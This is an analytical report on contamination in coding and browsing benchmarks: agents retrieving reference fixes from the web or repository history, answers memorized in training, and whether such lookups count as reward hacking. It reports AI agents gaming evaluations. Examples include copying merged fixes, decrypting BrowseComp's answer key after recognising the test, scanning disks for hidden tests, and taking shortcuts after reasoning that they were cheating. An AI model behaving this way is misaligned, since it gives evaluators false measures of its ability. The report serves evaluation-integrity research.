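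### How the estimate changes

The 26% depends on several assumptions. Let *r* be the share of retrieved passes that become failures in the strict harness, *d* the share of derived passes that do, and *g* the share of earlier failures that become passes. The published scores and the audit require that

401*r* + 236*d* − 94*g* = 103

The first estimate sets *d* and *g* to zero. Other plausible values change *r* by a few points in either direction:

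| Change to the assumptions | Calculation | Retrieved passes lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 103/401 | 26% |
| 5% of derived passes also fail (12 tasks) | 91/401 | 23% |
| 15 earlier failures become passes | 118/401 | 29% |
| The true share of retrieved passes is 50%, not 63% | 103/319 | 32% |
| The true share of retrieved passes is 75% | 103/478 | 22% |
| The true gap is 10 points | 73/401 | 18% |
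| The true gap is 18 points | 132/401 | 33% |

The last two rows use the ends of the margin of error for the gap.

Without assumptions about *d* and *g*, the counts allow any *r* from 0 to 49%. It would be zero if all the lost passes were derived, and 49% if Opus 4.8 kept every derived pass and also solved all 94 tasks it had failed before. Both extremes are implausible, but even at 49%, Opus 4.8 would still solve just over half of the tasks with a retrieved pass after the channels closed.

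The calculation also assumes that the strict harness blocked access to every fix. If Opus 4.8 got some repaired code through the package registries, a few of its 534 passes still depended on retrieval, and the 26% figure is too low.

Some results also change by chance. Gupta and colleagues ran Opus 4.8 five times on SWE-bench Pro without internet access. It solved 68.5% of the tasks on an average attempt and 73.0% in at least one of two attempts. The difference, 4.5 points, is the probability that the first attempt fails and the second succeeds. Between two identical runs, about 33 of the 731 tasks would therefore change from fail to pass, and about as many from pass to fail. These changes roughly cancel in a net loss such as Cursor's 103, but not when researchers start from a list of passes and count how many fail later.

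### Evidence from individual tasks

Cursor published only totals, so the estimate depends on an assumption about which passes disappeared. Dan and colleagues tracked individual tasks and found that, with GitHub blocked, an unnamed frontier model lost 114 (32%) of the 351 passes for which it had copied the fix.

Some of the 114 would probably have failed in a second run even with GitHub open. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, a task that Opus 4.8 had solved once had about a 7% chance of failing on another attempt. At that rate, about 23 of the 114 would have failed anyway. The remaining 91 are 26% of the copied passes, the same share as in the estimate for Opus 4.8. This correction may be too large, since copying a working fix should succeed more reliably than writing one. A figure between 26% and 32% is reasonable for this model, provided it did not find the same fixes on other sites.

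Dan and colleagues also cite a result from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, another revision of the benchmark, published by a separate group in September 2026. After that group blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If the blocking had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal. For comparison, when Dan and colleagues ran the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in two harnesses, it solved 15 tasks only in one and 21 only in the other.

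The net loss of 171 passes would be 23 points if the test covered all 731 tasks, more than either Opus 4.8 or Composer 2.5 lost in Cursor's study. However, Dan and colleagues don't name the model or give the number of tasks. They also hid test files, so some of the 186 lost passes may have depended on leaked tests. They don't report how many passes involved a lookup, so the share that depended on one can't be calculated. Only 15 failures became passes, which suggests that such changes are rare when the leaks are closed. If the same number applied to Opus 4.8, the estimate would rise from 26% to 29%.

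A third comparison comes from a Scale AI audit, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026). The audit examined successful runs for "violations", defined as passes with evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the benchmark. The most prominent kind was reading the fix in the repository's history. The comparison started with 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks that Anthropic's Fable 5 had passed, 36 of them with a violation. Its successor, Fable 5.1, committed violations on only four tasks. It passed 24 of the 36 tasks where Fable 5 had committed a violation, and 12 of the other 13.

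Fable 5.1 therefore lost a third of the passes that had involved a violation but only one of the 13 legitimate ones. This supports the assumption that most lost passes were retrieved ones, although 13 is too few for a precise comparison. Fable 5.1 is also a different model from Opus 4.8, and Luo and colleagues did not give all models the same access to the network and history.

The same audit found a much smaller loss between two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 104 tasks, 71 of them with a violation. GPT-6 Astra passed 96 of those 104 with no violations, so it failed at most 8 of the 71. Astra is the newer model and may be able to repair bugs that Sol needed to look up the fix for.

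| Comparison | Passes with a retrieved fix or violation | Lost afterward | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, from Jain's totals | About 401 | About 103 (assumed) | 26% |
| Unnamed model, Dan and colleagues | 351 | 114 | 32% |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, Luo and colleagues | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Luo and colleagues | 71 | At most 8 | At most 11% |

Older models may have needed the fixes more often. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on leaked history, GPT-5.4 passed 5.3% of the tasks after displaying the commit that contained the fix. Its score fell by 3.3 points, more than half of that share, when they removed the later commits. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 4.3% and 3.7 points. These ratios probably exaggerate the dependence, since the count leaves out agents that saw the fix in some other way, such as in a full log of changes. Gupta and colleagues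 also note that an agent may display the fix without needing it.

### Whether honest work suffered too

Some of the 103 lost passes may instead have depended on legitimate help, since Cursor's strict harness also removed online documentation and old commits. Several groups block the web despite this drawback. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, acknowledges that internet access can help with such work but blocks it to prevent copying. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better* notes that some bug reports contain links or images that an offline agent cannot open. Those missing details should matter less on SWE-bench Pro, where annotators rewrote the descriptions and listed the requirements.

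*BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best estimate of how much legitimate web access helps. Its tasks often require outside knowledge, and it gave agents a search tool and a web browser but blocked the repository that contained the solution. Search raised the average score of seven out of eight models, by at most 2.6 points, and lowered the eighth by 0.7. When the results are split by model and task type, search lowered scores in almost a third of the comparisons. Some agents, for instance, found advice for the wrong version of a library or followed search results that only shared a keyword with the problem.

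If Opus 4.8 lost 2 points in the strict harness because it lacked legitimate help, about 15 of the 103 lost passes were unrelated to retrieved fixes. The share of retrieved passes that depended on the lookup would then fall from 26% to 22%. The effect could be larger, since GPT-5.4 gained 8.2 points in a separate test by Chen and colleagues when the prompt encouraged it to use web search. A loss of 8 points for Opus 4.8 would reduce the share to 11%. But many of the tasks in that test came from specialized scientific software, on which GPT-5.4 gained the most, and SWE-bench Pro contains more ordinary projects.

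Dan and colleagues' results also suggest that few SWE-bench Pro tasks require the web. In their revised version, agents could reach only the server that runs the model, yet each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one system. The revision may have made offline work easier, though, because it dropped 89 tasks and added facts about the environment to five instructions, such as the lack of a network connection or a library's exact version. Opus 4.8 was not tested, so these results do not show how much it would lose offline.

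Dan and colleagues found a handful of tasks in which agents that could not download a library built a fake one. Cursor's strict harness mostly avoided this problem by leaving the package registries open. Gupta and colleagues allowed no internet access, and Opus 4.8 scored 4.5 points lower in their test than in Cursor's strict harness, even though the later commits were still in the containers. The lack of packages may be one reason, but the two groups also used different harnesses and prompts.

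The two kinds of loss can be hard to separate, as in a task from another benchmark in Luo and colleagues' audit. Three models had solved a robot-modeling task by downloading an existing description of the robot. Each model then made three new attempts without network access, and only one of the nine succeeded. In that attempt, Fable 5 wrote its own library for reading 3D files because it could not install one. The other eight may have failed because the models could not download the description, could not install the library, or both.

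Opus 4.6 showed only a small gap in Cursor's study, which is some evidence against legitimate help having a large effect. Such help could explain most of the 14.1-point drop only if Opus 4.8 depended on it far more than Opus 4.6 did. Losing it could still plausibly account for a few points.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Five test conditions would show how much each kind of access contributes:

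| Condition | Web | Repository history |
|---|---|---|
| A. Standard | Open | Complete, including later commits |
| B. History closed | Open | One new commit |
| C. Web closed | Package registries only | Complete, including later commits |
| D. Strict | Package registries only | One new commit |
| E. Only the fix blocked | Open except for pages and packages with the fix | Commits from before the fix |

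Conditions A and D repeat Cursor's experiment, while B and C each close one channel. Condition E is the most informative because it removes the fixes but keeps documentation and old commits. If Opus 4.8 scored about 73% in E, the missing fixes would explain nearly the whole drop. A score near 87% would mean that the drop came mainly from losing legitimate help.

Existing benchmarks use parts of this design. *Update from Hell* (2026), which tests agents on upgrading software libraries, blocks the project's repository and pull requests but allows downloads and documentation. Chen and colleagues also kept the older commits and removed the later ones.

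Condition E would be difficult to run because researchers would have to find and block every copy of the fix. In the robot-modeling task, the three models found the same content in different repositories, so Luo and colleagues blocked the whole network instead of individual addresses. If Opus 4.8 found an unblocked copy in condition E, its score would rise, and the increase would look like a benefit of documentation. Researchers would have to audit the trajectories and exclude or repeat any runs where this happened. They would also have to isolate the runs from one another, because in 6% of runs in an earlier version of *DoGBench*, agents copied from the trajectories of other agents on the same machine.

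Repeated runs are necessary because the effect of legitimate access may be only a few points. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Running all 731 tasks nine times in each of the five conditions would take about 33,000 attempts. Dan and colleagues spent an average of $2.90 per task in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and at that rate the attempts would cost about $95,000. Running only conditions D and E would cost about $38,000 and still measure how much legitimate help Opus 4.8 lost.

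## Answers remembered from training

Cursor's strict harness limits what an agent can look up during a test, but the model may already have seen the answer in training. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of public text and code, which can include a benchmark's reference fixes. Researchers call this training contamination. Jain measured only runtime contamination, in which the model gets the answer during the test, from the web or the files in its container.

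### Two ways to pass the same task

One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django's login function searched the database even when it received no username. The developers added two lines that stop the function if the username or password is missing.

An agent with web access can open the merged pull request and copy those two lines. A model trained on the pull request may be able to write them without internet access. The patch can be identical in both cases and receives the same credit.

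A lookup leaves a request to GitHub in the trajectory, but an agent that remembers a fix opens the right file and writes the right lines, as a skilled programmer would. Jain's auditor looked for retrieved answers, so it would probably have classified a remembered fix as derived.

Without internet access, a model can still use fixes it memorized in training, so Opus 4.8's 73.0% in the strict harness may include passes that relied on them. Memory could also have narrowed the 14.1-point gap, because Opus 4.8 can pass a task in both harnesses if it memorized a fix that it also looks up. This may explain some of the roughly 298 passes in which it retrieved the fix but did not depend on the lookup.

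The copyleft licenses in SWE-bench Pro's public set are only a legal deterrent. The fixes were on GitHub at least eight months before Opus 4.8 came out, and nothing technical prevented a company from training on them.

### OpenAI's analysis of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence of remembered fixes comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

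OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 knew the task's ID, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and it could change the instructions or write the opening words of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI published one example for each model:

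| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task ID and part of the description | The two lines of the Django login fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task ID and a summary of the change | Four lines that a fix deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library, and the comment above them |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task ID only | Most of a task's description and the changed lines of its fix, with line numbers |

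Gemini's answer is the most convincing evidence of memorization, because the prompt contained nothing the model could have used to work out the fix. The other two answers are weaker evidence. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact reference fix, but the model put the two lines too early in the function. As written, its patch would reject users who log in with another identifier, such as an email address. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the old code, which it could have learned from any earlier copy of Astropy. An agent taking the benchmark sees that code anyway, so it would only help to remember which lines to delete.

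OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks models answered from memory. Its examples show that models remember some fixes, but not how many points this adds to their scores.

OpenAI abandoned the benchmark because of flawed tasks as well as memorized answers. It reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of these had tests that required details missing from the task description. A model that solved every other task but none of these 82 would score about 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. Further gains would increasingly depend on the missing details, which a model can reproduce if the fix was in its training data.

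The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference fix word for word. This is somewhat reassuring about the 73.0%, but the analysis didn't cover Opus 4.8, because OpenAI published it three months before Anthropic released the model.

### An earlier test for memory

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, had already looked for signs that models remembered tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They withheld information that a programmer would normally need and checked whether models could answer anyway. To separate memory from general skill, they also ran two of their three tests on other sets of tasks. One contained mostly newer issues from the same projects, and another came from popular projects outside SWE-bench.

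Liang and colleagues gave ten models only a project's name and a bug report, and asked them to name a file that the reference fix changed. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with at most 53% on projects outside that benchmark. The gap remained after they excluded bug reports that mentioned file paths.

The researchers deleted the functions that the fix had changed and asked eight models to rewrite them from the bug report and the rest of the file. They counted how many five-token sequences (a token is a word or part of a word) in the answer also appeared in the developers' version. The highest overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on the newer issues and 13.9% on the outside projects.

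The same eight models received only the lines just before a change and had to continue the code. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

The function test gives the clearest evidence, because the overlap was much lower on newer issues from the same projects. The file-finding test is more ambiguous, because someone who knows Django well can often guess where a bug is without having seen the fix, and the outside projects include very large ones, such as PyTorch, where guessing is harder. The continuation test has no comparison with newer tasks, so some of its matches may be short, predictable lines. None of the three tests measures how many tasks a model would fail without its memory.

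### The claim about Qwen 2.5

AInauten News also repeated a claim of a much larger drop from the Geeky Gadgets article. Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model family, supposedly falls from 90% to between 30% and 40% on SST-2 after accounting for contamination. SST-2 is a 2013 benchmark in which a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.

The summaries don't cite a study, but the figures closely match those in *DCR* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2025). There, the Qwen 2.5 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters scored about 90% to 96% on SST-2, and their "adjusted" scores were 29% to 46%.

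Qwen 2.5 never took a clean version of the test to get these lower scores. Xu and colleagues calculated them with a formula:

adjusted accuracy = measured accuracy × (1 − contamination factor)

| Qwen 2.5 model | Measured accuracy | Contamination factor | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 89.5% | 0.50 | 44.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | 94.6% | 0.68 | 30.7% |
| 72 billion parameters | 95.8% | 0.68 | 30.4% |

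To obtain the factor, the researchers asked each model 20 questions at each of four levels, from general knowledge of the subject to the benchmark's own questions and answers. They judged by hand whether each response showed signs of contamination, then combined these judgments into a number between 0 and 1. General knowledge can raise this number. For a benchmark about fake news, one sample question is whether Trump is or was president, and a response that shows familiarity with him counts as contamination.

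The factor therefore estimates how much related material a model has seen, but the formula uses it as the share of correct answers that resulted from contamination. This is a mistake, as the adjusted score of 30% on SST-2 shows. The test has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Xu and colleagues caution that the adjusted figure does not accurately measure how a model would perform without contamination, though elsewhere they treat it as evidence that Qwen 2.5 does poorly on new examples.

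The researchers checked the formula by deliberately training models on benchmark material, then using it to adjust the inflated scores. For Qwen 2.5, they could compare the result only with another adjusted score, because no clean score existed. InstructLM, a smaller model family with little sign of earlier contamination, allowed a better check. Its larger version scored 29.2% on SST-2 before training on the test answers and 94.9% afterward. The formula reduced the second score to 42.5%, which was still 13 points too high.

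The two drops in the July article are therefore very different. Opus 4.8 was tested under both conditions, while the Qwen 2.5 figure comes from a formula and is a poor measure of how well the model classifies reviews.

### How to detect memory

Asking a model for a fix without showing it the code can produce strong evidence that it remembers the answer, as Gemini's response did. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic version of this test on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers revealed each bug report piece by piece, and human experts checked the model's answers for details it had not yet received. Every model tested showed signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, including cases where it only named the right file or function. Every model also recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

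Such prompts can mislead in both directions. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examines a similar method for math problems, in which a model sees the beginning of a problem and has to complete it word for word. When seven models were shown the first 80% of each problem from recent competitions, they completed 8.6% of the problems exactly. Most of the models could not have seen these problems before, but the missing part was often a stock phrase such as "Find m+n". When shown 60% or less, the models completed none exactly.

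The method can also fail to detect memorized material. Given the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them. A model that DeepSeek built by training it further did so for only 2.6%. Anand suggests that such a model may keep the benefit of having seen the problems but lose the exact wording, though the experiment does not prove this. OpenAI's failure to extract a complete SWE-bench Pro fix is therefore weak evidence that models have memorized none.

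Another approach is to alter the tasks so that they look unfamiliar but require the same repair. Chen, Yang and colleagues reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without fixing the bug. Scores fell for all four models:

| Model and tasks | Original | Altered | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
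| GPT-5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memory | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% | 0.0 |

Renaming had by far the largest effect of any single change, while rewording the bug reports made little difference. This suggests that the models relied on general knowledge of the projects, not just memory of particular fixes. Such knowledge, like where Django's login code is, also helps in real work, so not all of the drop reflects an unfair advantage.

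The last row is meant to show that the changes did not simply make the tasks harder, but it is weak evidence because GPT-5.4-mini solved only about 19 of the 110 newer tasks. If its score on them had fallen by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have lost about 4 points, close to the standard error of 3.6 points for a single run.

The most direct way to rule out remembered answers is to test a model on tasks newer than its training data. For example, Opus 4.8 scored 96.7% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report about the model, points out that the exam took place on March 21, after the training data ended. Runtime contamination would still be possible if the model had web access, because it could look up solutions published after the exam.

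New tasks may also be harder or easier than old ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored almost 30 points lower on the newer tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty. A better test of Opus 4.8's 73.0% would run the model in the strict harness on recent bugs from the same 11 projects, with fixes of similar size. A much lower score on the recent bugs would suggest that Opus 4.8 had remembered some of the older fixes.

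## Whether looking up the fix is reward hacking

Jain calls the lookups reward hacking, a term from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and a program rewards each success, which makes the successful behavior more likely. Gui defines reward hacking as earning a high reward without completing the intended task. In Cursor's experiment, Opus 4.8 received a benchmark score, not a training reward, but Jain uses the term for scores too.

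The argument for applying it to a copied fix has three steps:

1. SWE-bench Pro's builders want to measure how well an agent can work out a repair.
2. An agent that copies the reference fix passes without working out the repair.
3. Passing without doing the work that the benchmark is supposed to measure is reward hacking.

Step 3 is a definition, so the dispute is mostly about the benchmark's purpose and what the agent actually did. It also helps to separate three questions that the term tends to run together:

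- Does the score still measure the ability to repair bugs?
- Did the agent break a rule?
- Is the model inclined to take similar shortcuts in other work?

An agent can follow all its instructions and still produce a misleading score. It can also break a rule without affecting the score, because its search finds nothing.

### Lookups in ordinary programming

Programmers search the web all the time, and copying an existing fix is sometimes right. A company that runs an old version of qutebrowser might ask a programmer to add a fix the project has already released. An agent that ignored the merged pull request and wrote its own version would waste time and might introduce new bugs. Jain accepts that some benchmarks test how well agents use the material around a codebase, and broad access may be part of those tasks.

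SWE-bench Pro recreates a situation in which the bug is still open and the project has no fix yet. CAISI notes of SWE-bench Verified that an agent working on real software could not copy someone else's later solution. A score that depends on such copying poorly predicts how the agent will handle a new bug.

This objection applies only to looking up the fix. An agent may still use manuals and discussions of similar problems, which programmers could also read before the fix existed.

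Step 2 is harder to apply because an agent may take only a hint from what it finds, as Opus 4.8 did in the Druid run. *The Verification Horizon* calls lookups and history searches "hacking-susceptible" behaviors. This is more accurate than treating every search as a hack, because it leaves open whether a particular pass was legitimate.

Opus 4.8 could probably have solved about three quarters of the tasks with copied fixes without looking them up, so not every copied pass inflates the score. But an evaluator who sees only the patch can't tell which passes do.

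### CAISI's definition of cheating

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it works in practice, with a solution that makes the measurement invalid. SWE-bench Pro has such a gap, because its scoring program checks only whether the tests pass.

The definition does not require the agent to break an explicit rule or to know that it is doing something wrong. NIST's *Background*, the parent agency's introduction to CAISI's work, explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters for a valid measurement. It adds that looking up answers makes the comparison between agents unfair, because an agent that respects the purpose of the test scores lower than an equally skilled agent that looks them up.

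CAISI searched its old evaluation records and found several cases that fit the definition:

| Benchmark | Intended work | What an agent did instead | Runs that succeeded this way (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a bug | o3 read a newer version of the code on GitHub | 0.1% |
| Cybench | Find a secret string by breaking into a system or examining files | GPT-5 copied the string from a published walkthrough | 0.3% |
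| CVE-Bench | Attack a server through a particular security flaw | GPT-4o overloaded the server with random data | 4.8% |

CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install libraries. But o3 sometimes installed a newer version of the library it was repairing. The commands for the two kinds of installation can look almost identical. In one run, o3 wrote that it would download the developers' changes for "a lesson".

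CAISI found only two successful lookups by o3 in 498 tasks, and none by Opus 4. Jain's 63% for Opus 4.8 comes from a different benchmark and a less cautious counting method, but those factors alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

CAISI's definition is weakest when the evaluator's intent is unclear. CAISI says it ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran the benchmark without it, and that it discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly recommend either option. For SWE-bench Pro, however, the intent is fairly easy to infer. Scale AI chose projects with copyleft licenses to keep the fixes out of training data, which would make little sense if it wanted agents to look them up during the test.

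Copying the reference fix therefore counts as cheating under CAISI's definition, and step 1 of the argument holds for SWE-bench Pro. It would not hold for a benchmark that asked agents to find existing fixes and apply them to old versions of the code.

### BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires the web

BrowseComp is a harder case because using the internet does not by itself make a solution illegitimate. An agent is supposed to search the web to answer the benchmark's 1,266 questions, whose answers are difficult to find online.

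In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 detected that it was taking a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answer key instead of searching for the answer. This account comes from a machine-written summary in *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international record of AI incidents.

BrowseComp is supposed to measure whether an agent can find facts scattered across the web, and a decrypted answer key gives the answer without that search. Someone might argue that a benchmark for finding hard information should still reward the considerable skill this took, but by encrypting the key, the builders made clear that they didn't want agents to use it, whether or not the instructions said so.

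Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, records how the company corrected its scores. A better detection system found "unintended solutions" that the original one had missed, though the correction does not specify how many involved decryption:

| Setup | Unintended solutions found | What Anthropic did | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
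| One agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Several agents working together | 11 | Blocked the leaks and ran the questions again | 86.81% | 86.57% |

In the second setup, Opus 4.6 still answered eight of the 11 questions (73%) correctly after Anthropic blocked the leaks. This is close to the 74% estimated for Opus 4.8's retrieved fixes, but 11 questions are too few to conclude much from the similarity.

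Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. When its agents take the exam with web tools, they may search for relevant knowledge. But Anthropic blocks certain pages and marks an answer wrong if the agent got it from a source that discusses the exam's questions.

It can still be difficult to decide what an agent may read. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats lookup as part of the ability that live-web tests measure, but warns that scores can also reflect access to benchmark material. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides such contamination into three levels:

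- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: search results contain addresses that reveal the benchmark's name or a question's ID.
- *Question-context leakage*: the agent finds material behind the question, such as the article from which someone wrote it.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: the agent finds the answer to the benchmark question itself.

Question-context leakage is the most debatable of these. For a BrowseComp question, finding the original article may be what a good researcher would do. A merged pull request for a SWE-bench Pro task is more like an answer key because it contains the complete solution, even though programmers wrote it for each other and not for a benchmark.

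### Whether Opus 4.8 broke a rule

The UK's AI Security Institute uses a definition that depends more on rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or that the rules forbid. Jain did not publish Cursor's prompts, so outsiders can't check whether they told Opus 4.8 not to look for existing fixes. His results show that the score was misleading, but not that the model disobeyed its instructions.

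Evaluators can easily leave out a rule, as CAISI did in its prompts. The instructions for Cybench did not forbid walkthroughs, and those for CVE-Bench did not require agents to use the specified security flaw. An agent that crashed the server in another way therefore spoiled the measurement without breaking a stated rule. Another CVE-Bench rule was too broad because it barred agents from looking up more details of the flaw, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the program's source code. The new prompt allows the source code, forbids published analyses of the flaw and warns that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure.

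AISI's cybersecurity tests had defined limits and rules, yet every model it analyzed tried to cheat at least some of the time. When AISI asked about these attempts afterward, the models described them as wrong in less than half of the cases. They often said the actions were allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. But unclear instructions can't explain the runs in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

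### What happens when the prompt forbids lookups

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clear rule changes what agents do. They ran three open-weight models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, three times per task with each of two prompts. The default prompt asked the agent to fix the bug and neither allowed nor forbade lookups. The other prompt required an original solution. It banned using the project's online repository, later commits, newer copies in installed packages and code remembered from training, even "for reference", and warned that the evaluators would discard any solution that broke these rules.

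The researchers removed later commits from all the containers. Three AI judges then read each trajectory and decided by majority vote whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, including writing code it remembered from the project.

| Model | Prompt | Web | Tasks solved | Runs with an attempted shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | Open | 80.6% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | Blocked | 71.2% | 58.7% |
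| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Shortcuts forbidden | Open | 73.4% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Open | 87.7% | 84.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Blocked | 75.1% | 83.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Shortcuts forbidden | Open | 75.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Open | 89.6% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Blocked | 76.9% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Shortcuts forbidden | Open | 76.9% | 13.8% |

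Blocking the web lowered the scores but barely changed how often agents attempted a shortcut. Many still tried to reach the project's website, and more of them turned to the local history or their memory. The instruction greatly reduced the attempts, even though the fixes remained online. The share of runs in which agents tried to reach the original project fell from 30–68% to at most 0.2%. Most of the remaining shortcut attempts involved memory.

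With the web open, the instruction also lowered each score to within about 2 points of the score with the web blocked. The number of passes lost was roughly a fifth of the number that the judges had linked to a successful shortcut, so the agents, as with Opus 4.8, could apparently solve most of those tasks without help.

These results suggest that many lookups under a default prompt happen because the fix is easy to reach and nobody has told the agent not to use it, rather than out of defiance. Most agents stop looking for the fix when the prompt forbids it. But that prompt also threatens to discard the solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule alone would have worked as well.

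The judges also seem to have missed some violations. Two of the researchers checked Qwen's runs on 100 tasks in each condition. With the web open and shortcuts forbidden, they found attempted shortcuts in 33 runs, while the judges found them in only 21. Under the default prompt, the researchers found them in 91 runs, so the improvement was still large. The sample favored tasks whose results differed between conditions, so these counts do not give the rates for the whole benchmark.

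The researchers did not test Opus 4.8, and another model might respond less to the same prompt. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using such instructions in addition to technical barriers. CAISI also advises evaluators to check that agents follow the rules and to discard or fail runs that break them.

### Opus 4.8 in Gui's experiment

Gui's study is the main evidence that Opus 4.8 does not always search for a finished fix. The 20 tasks came from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and none was in an existing public benchmark. Gui chose problems that models solved only some of the time, and ran each model three times per task. Agents could read the code and propose a fix but not edit files.

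Gui sorted attempts to find the answer into three levels of severity:

| Severity | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Looks for later versions with ordinary tools | Requests the fix from GitHub or reads a newer branch |
| High | Searches git's raw storage | Looks for commits that no label marks |
| Critical | Searches outside the repository | Scans the disk for newer source code or hidden tests |

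Nearly all of the eight other models made such attempts, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached all three levels in one run. Its task was to repair a fault in Linux's networking code. It reasoned that benchmark builders often copy a whole repository and reset it to an earlier version, so the fix might still be there. It searched for later commits, tried to connect to the Linux project's website and looked through the disk for another copy of the code. When this failed, it went back to planning its own repair.

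Gui's records contain only one entry for Opus 4.8, a search of the installed packages during an FFmpeg task. The task was to repair a build that could not connect to a software library, so checking the packages was a normal part of the work, and Gui did not consider it reward hacking. Kimi K2.7's only entry on the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks was also a package search, for the same problem.

Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the reward-hacking problem that users reported in earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with Jain's audit of the same model, and chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If Opus 4.8 had looked for the fix in 57% of Gui's runs, the share with a web lookup in Cursor's audit, the probability of finding no attempt on any of the 20 tasks would be less than one in ten million, even counting the three runs on each task as one.

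The two experiments differed in several ways that could have affected the model's behavior:

| | Jain | Gui |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 731 from a public benchmark | 20 from a private collection |
| Web | Open | Blocked |
| Later commits | Left in place where the task included them | Removed |
| Agent's work | Change the code | Read the code and propose a repair |
| Effort setting | Max | Not given |
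| What counted | Retrieving the known answer | Trying to find it, even without success |

The blocked network is probably not enough to explain the contrast. Gui counted failed requests, and several other models made them. Ludwig and colleagues also found that blocking web access hardly reduced attempts, although Opus 4.8 may react differently from the three models they tested.

The prompts and the type of work are more promising explanations. Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. Gui's prompt put the agent in a planning mode, where it could finish by describing a reasonable repair. In Cursor's runs, the "max" setting may also have led Opus 4.8 to take more steps and try more approaches. The model may also have recognized some SWE-bench Pro tasks and known that a public fix existed. Neither study tested these factors separately for Opus 4.8.

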